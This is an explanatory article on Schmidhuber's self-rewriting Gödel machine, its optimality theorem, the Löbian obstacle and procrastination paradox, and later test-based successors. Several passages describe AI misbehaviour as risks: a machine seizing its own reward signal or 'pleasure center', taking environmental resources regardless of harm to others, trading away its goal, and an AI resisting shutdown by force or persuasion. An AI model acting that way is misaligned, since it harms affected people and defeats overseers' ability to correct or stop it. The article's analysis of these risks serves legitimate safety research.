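# Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and his views on existential risk from AI

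## How a Gödel machine rewrites itself: the design of 2003 to 2009

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a computer scientist who works on neural networks and on programs that learn how to learn. He is a scientific director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than leaving the code alone. He set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised the paper until 2006.

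In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presents his design as a formal version of remarks by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

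A utility function is a formula that gives every outcome a number, which the machine tries to maximize. A formal proof is a list of statements. Each is either an axiom, which the system takes as given, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to write statements about proofs as statements about numbers, and used it to build a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and no such system can prove its own consistency. Schmidhuber's machine uses Gödel's self-reference and is subject to the same limits.

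### The parts of the machine

The hardware can be any ordinary computer. It runs once, in discrete steps numbered 1 to T, where T may be unknown in advance. At each step, its whole memory is a string of bits, *s*, which holds a clock, the inputs from the outside world, the outputs to it, and a program, *p*.

At the start *p* has two components that run side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment and collects rewards. It can be any standard learning algorithm, and Schmidhuber expects it to be mediocre. The other is the proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite of *p* together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. Because both components are bits in memory, a rewrite can replace either or both. The only parts of memory it can't change are those the hardware controls, such as the clock and the input.

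The goal enters as a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *r*(τ) is the reward at step τ, *Env* is the state of the environment, and *E* is the expected value under a probability distribution μ. The machine may not know μ, only a set of distributions that includes μ. Utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, given the current state of its memory and environment. The formula accounts for time spent on proofs, since each step uses up part of a finite life, and for actions that lengthen that life.

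The user can replace this formula with any other utility function, such as one that seeks the best worst case or the most reward per unit of time. *2006* (2007), a survey of 75 years of AI, describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function".

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs premises. The initial program contains an axiom system with six kinds of statement:

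| Kind of axiom | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes memory from one step to the next | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Reward | What counts as reward or punishment, and what actions and computations cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | The world follows some computable probability distribution |
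| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings | The usual textbook axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including *p* | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula above |

The fifth row looks circular, because *p* contains the axioms and the axioms describe *p*. Schmidhuber answers that a program can contain a routine that prints the program's own text, which programmers have long known how to write. The environment row matters more in practice. It can allow any computable world or only one whose behavior the designer fully knows beforehand, and the stricter it is, the more the machine can prove.

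### From a proof to a switch

The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that output proofs, instead of trying out proofs one by one. A short program can print a very long proof, so this method reaches some long proofs much sooner than going through all proofs in order of length.

A proof technique may read any part of memory, but it can act on the proof and the proposed rewrite only through six instructions. *Get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof. *Apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result; if the rule does not apply, the machine stops testing that technique. *Delete-theorem* removes a theorem to free memory. *Set-switchprog* marks a stretch of scratch memory as the proposed rewrite, a program called *switchprog*. *State2theorem* adds the contents of part of the memory to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. *Check* tests whether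 the proof has reached its goal. None of the six can insert an incorrect step, so the machine never has to verify a finished proof. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a shorter version from 2005, omits *delete-theorem*.

*State2theorem* is unusual because it lets the machine establish facts about its memory by reading it, instead of deriving them from the initial state. Proofs can therefore use information from the outside world. It also saves work, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. Because memory changes while the machine reads it, the instruction first tests whether reading would disturb the bits in question, and does nothing if so. In Schmidhuber's illustration, a call at step 7,770,000 yields a theorem about step 7,775,555, because the test and the reading of the clock took 5,555 steps.

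*Check* looks for one form of statement, the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

The *switchbit* is a single bit that starts at 0. The symbol ⊕ means "the same memory, except that this bit has the value shown". So the theorem compares two futures that differ at step *t*₁ only in this bit. With a 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, and with a 0, it keeps running *p*. According to the theorem, utility is higher with the 1.

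When the last line of a proof has this form, *check* works out whether enough time remains before step *t*₁. If so, *check* sets the bit to 1, waits until the clock has passed *t*₁, and starts *switchprog*. There is no other way to set the bit or start a rewrite. According to *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), *switchprog* may then change everything in memory, "including p", except the parts reserved for hardware.

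### The global optimality theorem

This process resembles hill climbing, which repeatedly makes changes that help but gets stuck when a small gain now blocks a larger one later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which has a short proof, states that the machine avoids this problem. If the axiom system is consistent, then for any formalizable utility function, running the *switchprog* already found has higher utility than waiting for a different one that the searcher might find later.

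1. The machine switches only after it has proved the target theorem.
2. The right-hand side of that theorem is the utility of leaving the bit at 0. In that future *p* keeps running, and *p* contains the proof searcher. So the right-hand side already includes every later rewrite that the searcher would find and carry out, with the rewards it would bring and the time it would take to find.
3. Suppose that waiting for a later rewrite were worth at least as much as switching now. Then the right-hand side would be at least as large as the left, and the target theorem would be false.
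4. But the machine has proved the target theorem. If the axiom system proves no falsehoods, the supposition in step 3 is wrong, and switching now beats waiting.

The design depends on step 2. The Gödel machine compares new code with old code that keeps searching for something better. This is a much harder test for new code to pass than a greedy method's comparison with old code that never changes.

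Step 4 needs slightly more than the consistency Schmidhuber assumes. A formal system can be free of contradictions and still prove a false statement if one of its axioms is false. The theorem holds for a machine whose axioms are true of its hardware and its world.

In an invented example, a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and is now at step 200,000. Its present code earns 1 point every 10 steps. Its proof searcher has found a rewrite that would earn 1 point every 5 steps and delete the proof searcher. Any rewrite takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. According to the axioms, no code can earn more than 1 point every 5 steps.

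Switching now leaves 799,000 steps that earn points, for a total of 159,800. Suppose that the searcher, if it passed over this rewrite, would find an equally good one 10,000 steps later. Waiting would then earn 1,000 points from the old code, followed by 789,000 steps at the new rate, for a total of 158,800. Every 10 steps of delay loses a point, so switching now is better than waiting, and the target theorem is true. A greedy method would also have switched, but on a much easier test, because it would have compared 159,800 with the 80,000 points that the old code would earn if it were never replaced.

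The methods give different results if the example is changed so that the axioms allow code earning 1 point per 4 steps, and the old program is on course to find such code in 10,000 steps. Waiting now yields 198,250 points, while the rewrite that deletes the searcher still yields only 159,800. The target theorem is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms will never prove it, whereas the greedy method would switch and be stuck at the middling rate. A variant of the rewrite that keeps the searcher running at its old speed earns at the middling rate during the search, spends time on a second switch, and then earns at the top rate. It yields 199,050 points, so installing it at once is better than waiting.

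The same reasoning addresses the worry that the first switch may replace the proof searcher itself and so allow a later switch to do harm. Schmidhuber replies that the machine makes the first change only if that change is provably useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. There is no separate level for improving the improver, or any level above that, because a single proof has to cover them all.

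The theorem is "global" only in a restricted sense. Given the axioms and the time left, switching to the new code is better than anything the current searcher would have delivered by continuing. The new code need not be the best program that exists, and if the searcher is weak, the switch only has to beat a weak alternative.

Within those terms, the machine can make almost any rewrite. It might only shift time from proving to acting, or replace its axioms with more convenient theorems derived from them. It might spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. It can even change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one, a property later writers call goal preservation. It may delete its own proof searcher and become, in Schmidhuber's word, "dumb", if it lives in a world where the most reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as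 possible. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does no harm.

### The first search and the constant it hides

The machine needs a way to search for proofs before it has improved anything. Measuring how much reward a program brings over the machine's lifetime would take that whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one program by running it. Checking a proof takes little time by comparison. Schmidhuber therefore adapts a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin devised for searching among programs, and uses it to search among proof techniques.

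Each proof technique *w* gets a prior probability *P*(*w*). If the programming language has *K* instructions and *w* is *l* instructions long, a natural choice is *P*(*w*) = *K*⁻ˡ, which gives shorter techniques higher probability. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, it takes every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, runs it for 2ⁱ·*P*(*w*) steps, and erases its scratch work. If the language has 10 instructions, phase 10 allows 1,024 steps, of which a one-instruction technique gets about 102, a two-instruction technique about 10, and a three-instruction technique 1. Each technique gets twice as many steps in the next phase.

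If some technique alone would find the proof in *f* steps, this search finds it in at most about *f*/*P*(*w*) steps. The factor 1/*P*(*w*) stays the same however hard the problem is, so it disappears in O() notation, which describes growth rates, and the search counts as optimal. In practice the factor is enormous. With 10 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a factor of 10²⁰. If that technique needs 1,000 steps, the search needs on the order of 10²³, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about three million years. Adding one more instruction to the technique would increase that to about thirty million years.

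Schmidhuber acknowledges this. He argues that the utility function, unlike O(), counts every step, so the machine can gain utility by reducing the constant, and it can rewrite the searcher itself. Some proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile may be easy. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, the machine only has to show that utility would be higher with the change than without it, not calculate either value. He also describes an optional extension in which the machine keeps every technique that has succeeded and spends half of its later search time on programs that begin with the latest one.

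All of this helps only after the slow search has found the first proof. Schmidhuber's conclusion therefore leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems a designer should include as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to discover them from scratch.

### Hutter's fixed proof searchers

The methods most similar to the Gödel machine came from Marcus Hutter, who worked at the same institute. His *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes HSEARCH, a method that takes a problem specification and runs three processes at once. The first uses 10 percent of the computing time to go through all possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that a program solves the problem within some time bound, it adds that program to a list. The second uses another 10 percent to calculate the listed programs' time bounds for the given input. The third uses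 the remaining 80 percent to run whichever program currently has the lowest bound.

If *p* is any program that provably solves the problem within time *t*ₚ(*x*), then HSEARCH takes at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where the middle term covers the time needed to calculate the bound. Asymptotically, then, it is at worst five times slower than the fastest program with a proof, even if nobody knows that program. (Schmidhuber credits HSEARCH with a factor barely above 1; in the 2002 paper Hutter gets it down to just over 4 and no further.) The catch is *c*ₚ, which doubles with every extra bit in the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, already puts *c*ₚ above 10³⁰⁰.

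Unlike HSEARCH, which answers one question at a time, Hutter's AIXI(t,l) acts in an environment and collects rewards, as the Gödel machine does. It is a cut-down version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer can run. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes a set-up phase in which AIXI(t,l) examines every string of a given length *L* and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates its expected reward. In each cycle after that, it runs all the programs covered by these proofs that are up to *l* bits long, for up to *t* steps each, and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest reward estimate. The set-up time grows as *L*²·2ᴸ and the time per cycle as *t*·2ˡ.

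In both systems the part that searches for proofs is fixed, so no proof they find can change how they search. Schmidhuber says the resulting slowdowns are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and neither system can ever reduce them. HSEARCH also requires programs that are correct for every possible input, even when the user cares about only one, while a Gödel machine has to prove only what affects its utility.

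The two approaches are easy to combine, since a Gödel machine can use AIXI(t,l) as its first problem solver. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over. AIXI(t,l) alone would get no reward until it had finished its vast set-up phase. A Gödel machine with suitable axioms could find a short proof that interrupting the set-up to press the lever would bring more reward.

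Schmidhuber claims that nothing in principle prevents a Gödel machine from proving and using a drastic speed-up. This is a real advantage over Hutter's approach, but only if a given machine finds such a proof within its lifetime. That depends on its axioms and on the same kind of exhaustive search that makes Hutter's constants so large.

### Improvements that have no proof

Schmidhuber notes that the machine's main limit comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Some true statements cannot be proved in a consistent axiom system that includes arithmetic, and "this rewrite would raise utility" can be one of them. The machine must ignore such a rewrite, even with unlimited computing power. For some environments and utility functions, it never proves any target theorem, so it runs its initial code for its entire lifetime. A real machine also misses every improvement whose proof needs more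 time or memory than it has.

Schmidhuber is not troubled by this. If there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, he writes, "then humans cannot do much either". That is a fair account of mathematics but not of engineering, where people adopt unproved improvements all the time because they worked when someone tried them. The machine can use observations as premises, but it cannot adopt a rewrite because of a good track record unless it can use that record and its axioms to prove that the rewrite is useful.

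The invented example shows this drawback. Without the axiom that 1 point per 5 steps is the maximum, the rewrite that deletes the searcher may still be the best one available, but the machine may be unable to rule out that its searcher would find something better. In that case, it keeps the old code and earns 80,000 more points by the end of its lifetime, when it could have earned 159,800.

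## What the proof guarantees and what it leaves out: the debate of 2010 to 2014

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what would happen to an AI's values over a series of AIs, each designing a better one. People might give the first system values they approve of, but Chalmers saw no guarantee that later systems would keep them. In a crisis, an AI might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right. The final system could be dangerous without being hostile. Chalmers argued that if a far more intelligent system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

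Schmidhuber replied in *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. He pointed to the Gödel machine, which preserves its values because it adopts a new utility function only if the switch is useful according to the old one. But he did not present this as a route to safe AI. Some researchers hoped to build "provably friendly" AI, with a proof that the system and all its successors would keep certain benign values. Schmidhuber wrote that attempts to ensure that only such AIs exist "seem doomed", because users will plug in their own goals.

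Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), urged caution about bold claims from AI researchers who promote their own frameworks, and noted that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. Both points concern whether anyone can build the machine, and neither refutes Schmidhuber's claim about values. But that claim is narrower than it may sound, because a machine can keep a bad goal, and it can also reason correctly toward a good goal from false axioms.

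### What it means to keep a goal

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could not switch to a program that installs a "bogus" utility function, one that promises huge rewards for nothing, because the machine has to judge the switch by its present function. For example, a hypothetical machine might get a point for every crate that anyone stacks in a warehouse, while a proposed rewrite would award a million points per step whatever happens. The target theorem compares the futures with and without the rewrite by the number of crates stacked. Code that earns points regardless of stacking leads to fewer stacked crates, so the theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms will never prove it.

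This rules out only changes that the old function rejects. If a rival offered to stack 10,000 crates on condition that the machine then adopt the rival's goal, the old function might approve the deal. The machine would then replace its original goal on the basis of a valid proof.

The machine also never evaluates whether its goal is worth having. Chalmers contrasted David Hume's view that any degree of intelligence can go with any values with Immanuel Kant's view that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject bad values it had inherited. The Gödel machine's design fits Hume's view. A better proof searcher makes the machine better at maximizing its utility function, but the machine has no other standard by which to judge that function foolish or cruel.

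In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, the machine deletes its proof searcher and repeats one action forever. By the standard of the global optimality theorem, this is a complete success. In the 2003 paper, that action activates the machine's "pleasure center". In another example, the machine spends 10 of its 100 years building faster hardware "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment". Its proof has to show that the later gain in reward outweighs the reward lost during those 10 years. Harm to anyone else who needed the resources counts only if the designer included it in the utility function.

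The standard utility function is also open to manipulation, because it adds up reward signals that reach the machine from outside. A machine that found a way to make their source send the maximum signal forever would achieve the highest possible utility, regardless of what the designer meant the signals to measure.

### Consistent axioms can be false

The optimality theorem needs axioms that are true, not merely consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system *T* that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "*T* is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent even though its new axiom is false.

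A real machine is more likely to be wrong about its surroundings. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a liter of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which lasts at most 100 years and ends earlier if it runs out of gasoline or falls off a cliff. Its axioms state that the world follows a probability distribution in which hard-to-compute events are unlikely. If somebody moves the depots according to an elaborate scheme, the axioms remain free of contradiction, but the robot may run out of gasoline while following a search plan that is provably the best available under them.

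Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that the most realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. Using probabilities protects consistency, since an occasional failure does not contradict a prediction with a probability of 99 percent, but it does not ensure that the 99 percent is correct. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent based on proof must assume some prior distribution over environments, and that even an agent that only calculates correlations between its actions and its observations assumes that its memory is reliable.

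Proofs are still desirable because some risks recur at every rewrite, a concern of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. If each rewrite had an independent 1 percent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. A proof is only as strong as its axioms, but if they are true, the hundredth rewrite is as safe as the first. The argument applies best to changes inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. It also assumes that an agent can find a suitable proof each time, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found to be much harder than it looks.

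### The Löbian obstacle

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares state the difficulty briefly and apply it to Gödel machines. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that also published Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work.

Their agent makes one observation, *o*, and then chooses one action, *a*, with expected utility *EU*(*o*, *a*). It has a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation and could be as simple as "do nothing". It also has a *suggester*, an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof, in some formal theory *T*, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If a *verifier* finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes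 the fallback action.

Anyone who believes that everything *T* proves is true can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. The question is whether the agent can use the same argument about a successor. Suppose action *a* is a rewrite that hands the next choice to a new suggester-verifier agent with a theory *T′*. To approve the rewrite, the old agent must prove that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the new fallback.

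The second part causes the trouble. By reading the successor's code, the old agent can establish that the successor will either take its fallback or take an action that comes with a proof in *T′*. It then has to get from "there is a proof that this action is good" to "this action is good". For that it needs a trust schema, a rule covering every statement φ about numbers, which can also stand for observations and actions:

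$$T \vdash \forall n\,\bigl(\Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)\bigr)$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and □ with the subscript *T′* means "there is a proof in *T′* that". In words, *T* proves that whatever *T′* proves is true.

If the successor uses the same theory, which is the natural choice, then *T* and *T′* are identical. When φ is "0 = 1", the schema becomes "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is another way of stating that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

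Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, goes further. If *T* proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for any one statement φ, then *T* already proves φ. The argument runs as follows, with □ now standing for provability in *T*:

1. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence *L* that is equivalent, in *T*, to "if □*L*, then φ".
2. Suppose □*L*. Then *T* has a proof of "if □*L*, then φ". It also has a proof of □*L*, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that *T* can describe. Together these give a proof of φ. All of this reasoning fits inside *T*, so *T* proves "if □*L*, then □φ".
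3. Add the assumption that *T* proves "if □φ, then φ". Combined with step 2, this gives "if □*L*, then φ".
4. That statement is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*, and therefore also □*L*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

A theory that asserts that whatever it proves is true therefore proves every statement. An agent using such a theory could prove that every action is at least as good as its fallback, so its verifier would accept any action. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it lacks the schema and cannot justify a successor by this argument, even one that is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

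The obstacle blocks a general argument, but an agent can still approve a successor if it can work out what the successor will do. This is little help when the rewrite is meant to create something more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its individual choices, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

### Two problems for Gödel machines

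Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as the same machine. The first problem is that the machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same theory. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

Their second problem concerns the target theorem's requirement that new code do strictly better than the present code. The present code contains a verifier that accepts any proof in *T*. If *T* were inconsistent, it would prove every target theorem, and the searcher might happen on a proof that installs the best program possible. A consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule out that its present code is about to do as well as any code could. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove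 any action strictly better than carrying on. Schmidhuber's relaxed test, which requires only that a change do no harm, does not help much, because the machine would still have to show that the change is at least as good as a fallback that might turn out to be optimal.

This conclusion is too strong in one kind of case. Suppose the axioms limit the rate at which any code can earn points, the present code earns less than that limit, and a rewrite would reach it. If the machine kept searching instead, it could at best match that rate later, after earning less in the meantime. It can then prove that switching now is better without assuming that its own proofs are correct. The world Schmidhuber describes, in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, can be such a case.

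In this light, Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof, that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the machine's proof searcher is worthwhile, looks harder. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and to know that, the machine would have to trust what it proves. A known, finite lifetime helps in principle, because a finite computation can then settle whether the searcher will run into a contradiction before that lifetime ends, but the direct way to settle it is to run the search.

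### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use a small example to explain why it is dangerous for the agent to take its own reliability for granted. They imagine an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

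With the trust schema and a single theory for all versions, this reasoning becomes a formal proof, and the verifier accepts it. With ZFC and no schema, the proof fails, so the agent takes its fallback action, which in this example is to press the button. The obstacle that blocks safe rewrites therefore also blocks endless delay, and a good repair has to allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay. Almost the same paradox also arises in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle.

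A deadline would break the loop, because at the last step no later version is left to press the button. Every Gödel machine has a last step, but Schmidhuber allows for machines that cannot predict when it will come.

### Seven rewrites, or infinitely many

Since an agent and its successor cannot share a theory, the simplest fix is to give them different ones. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and build each further theory by adding the trust schema for the theory below it. An agent that uses *T*₇ can then vouch for a successor that uses *T*₆, which can vouch for one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses *T*₀, and the argument cannot justify another rewrite. Starting with a higher theory allows more rewrites, but always a limited number, and each successor has a weaker theory.

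Fallenstein found a more promising series of theories in 2013. All of them prove only truths, and each proves a trust schema for the next. The numbering goes up instead of down, so the series never ends. But the schema covers only statements of the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" has this form if the world is computable. "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not, because it sets no limit on how late that time may be. Excluding such statements blocks the reasoning of the procrastination paradox.

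Expected utility can fit the required form too. Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so that the total over infinitely many steps stays finite. The claim that one such total is at least as large as another then becomes a claim about every pair of finite partial sums, with an allowance for the remaining steps. If the values are computable fractions, a computer can check each case. Fallenstein and Soares regarded this as a partial solution and left a fully satisfying one as an open problem.

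Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers the blunter remedy of restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. This would be a large concession for a Gödel machine, because its main advantage over Hutter's systems, whose proof searchers are fixed, is that it can rewrite all of its code.

### What remains of the optimality theorem

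None of this refutes the global optimality theorem, which applies only once the machine has proved a target theorem. The Löbian obstacle affects how often a machine can prove one. The proof may be easy when the new code will press a lever forever, but the general argument fails when the new code will go on improving itself by proof. Fallenstein and Soares had difficulty adapting their repairs to Schmidhuber's design. An intelligence explosion would need a long series of rewrites that preserve this capacity for self-improvement, and the proof for the first would have to cover all the later ones.

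Schmidhuber's general reply to worries about unprovable statements, written before the work on the Löbian obstacle, is that humans face the same limits. He is right about proof, since no mathematician can prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. But mathematicians rely on ZFC anyway, and an engineer who believes that its theorems are true can approve a successor that uses it. The Gödel machine cannot act on such a belief. Its designer could add "everything *T* proves is true" as an axiom, but the machine would then have a stronger theory than *T* and be unable to approve successors that use that stronger theory.

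Schmidhuber also considers Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. He answers that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, have since made both sides of this exchange precise. They prove that no automatic test that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any such test, they construct a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Guarantees are possible when the test covers only a bounded amount of behavior, but they then apply only to the bounded score. The Gödel machine does not contradict this result because, although it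 accepts no bad rewrites if its axioms are true, it misses many good ones.

### Later work on trusting successors

The obstacle does not depend on set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agents can form self-referential sentences. Their principles about knowledge are the same ones that Löb's argument uses about proof. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that a class of self-improving programs is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in a sense that extends the machine's optimality guarantee to them, and that no general procedure can decide whether a change to such a program is an improvement.

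In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use probabilistic reasoning instead of proof, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face.

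Their first result is for an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how that behavior came about. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an alternative that produces the same outward behavior without it. The two have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because an agent that chooses everything at once makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

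The second result is for an agent that decides one situation at a time, which is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. It also assumes that if some overall policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it nearly assumes that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. They also try weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

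## From proving improvements to testing them, 2011 to 2026

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, worked with him on building a Gödel machine and published papers about it in 2011 and 2012. The first showed that implementing the proof search in different ways leads to a family of possible machines. When Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him in 2013 for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink considered half of the job done, since a program could inspect and change itself at any moment while running but could not yet prove anything about the result.

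The working half was a programming system called Sleight. Code running in Sleight can read and alter the interpreter that executes it, including the value of every variable and the list of unfinished function calls. Because Sleight keeps all code in variables, a program always has access to its own source. Steunebrink planned to run the problem solver and the proof searcher side by side on Sleight. A scheduler, which the searcher could also rewrite, would divide time between them.

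Steunebrink pointed out that a machine that adjusted itself every night at two o'clock could change anything, but could not control when it did so. Sleight divides computation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself. A process could cripple itself this way, but it could not crash the underlying system.

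For the proofs, Steunebrink still had to write down Sleight's rules of operation in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about, and he thought Löb's theorem might be an obstacle. Automated theorem provers also usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change in the meantime, but here it included the prover itself, which was running with limited time and memory. Steunebrink already doubted that anyone could program an ultimate algorithm, start it and leave it to run. He expected AI to need something closer to an upbringing, which he called "the raising of the machines".

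### Small changes that can be undone

Three years later he had a grant for that other approach. His proposal, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, lists three objections to proof. First, proofs rest on idealized assumptions that inaccurately and incompletely describe the world and the constraints people want to impose. Second, because of Löb's theorem, self-modifying systems that rely on proof progressively lose trust in their future selves. Third, finding a rewrite that is both worthwhile and provable takes either tremendous foresight or an intractable search. Even a perfect theorem prover would address only the third objection.

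Steunebrink's alternative was "experience-based AI", in which a system makes very small changes that add to what is already there instead of overwriting it. The system rates each change against experience over time, then phases it in or drops it. In the slides for *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), Steunebrink called this a backward-looking "proof" of improvement and named a working system, AERA, that grows its knowledge this way from a small seed program.

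A change that can be undone needs no guarantee in advance, as long as its damage shows up early and stays small. But Steunebrink argued that an AI's ethical values have to stabilize before it can use force or persuasion to stop someone from pressing its off switch, because after that nobody can count on being able to undo a change.

Schmidhuber had used the same principle in the 1990s, well before the Gödel machine. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) summarizes the method. An agent modifies its own policy and keeps a stack of its past modifications. From time to time it checks whether reward has come in faster since each surviving modification than before it, and it undoes the modifications that fail this test.

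A hypothetical agent earns 100 points in its first 1,000 steps and then makes change A. It earns 150 points in the next 1,000 steps, makes change B, and earns 130 in the 1,000 after that. It has averaged 0.130 points a step since B, less than the 0.140 it has averaged since A, so it undoes B. It keeps A because 0.140 is higher than its lifetime average of about 0.127. A gets credit for all the rewards that came after it, including those from later changes that built on it. The agent needs no axioms about its world, but it can't tell a good change from good luck, so a useless change survives if rewards rise because the world has become easier.

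Schmidhuber described the algorithm as "waiting to be re-discovered". Later systems named after the Gödel machine closely resemble it, but they use benchmark scores instead of lifetime reward.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

For most changes to a modern AI agent, nobody can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool. The tool should help an agent that writes software, but whether it does depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore test each change instead of trying to prove that it will help.

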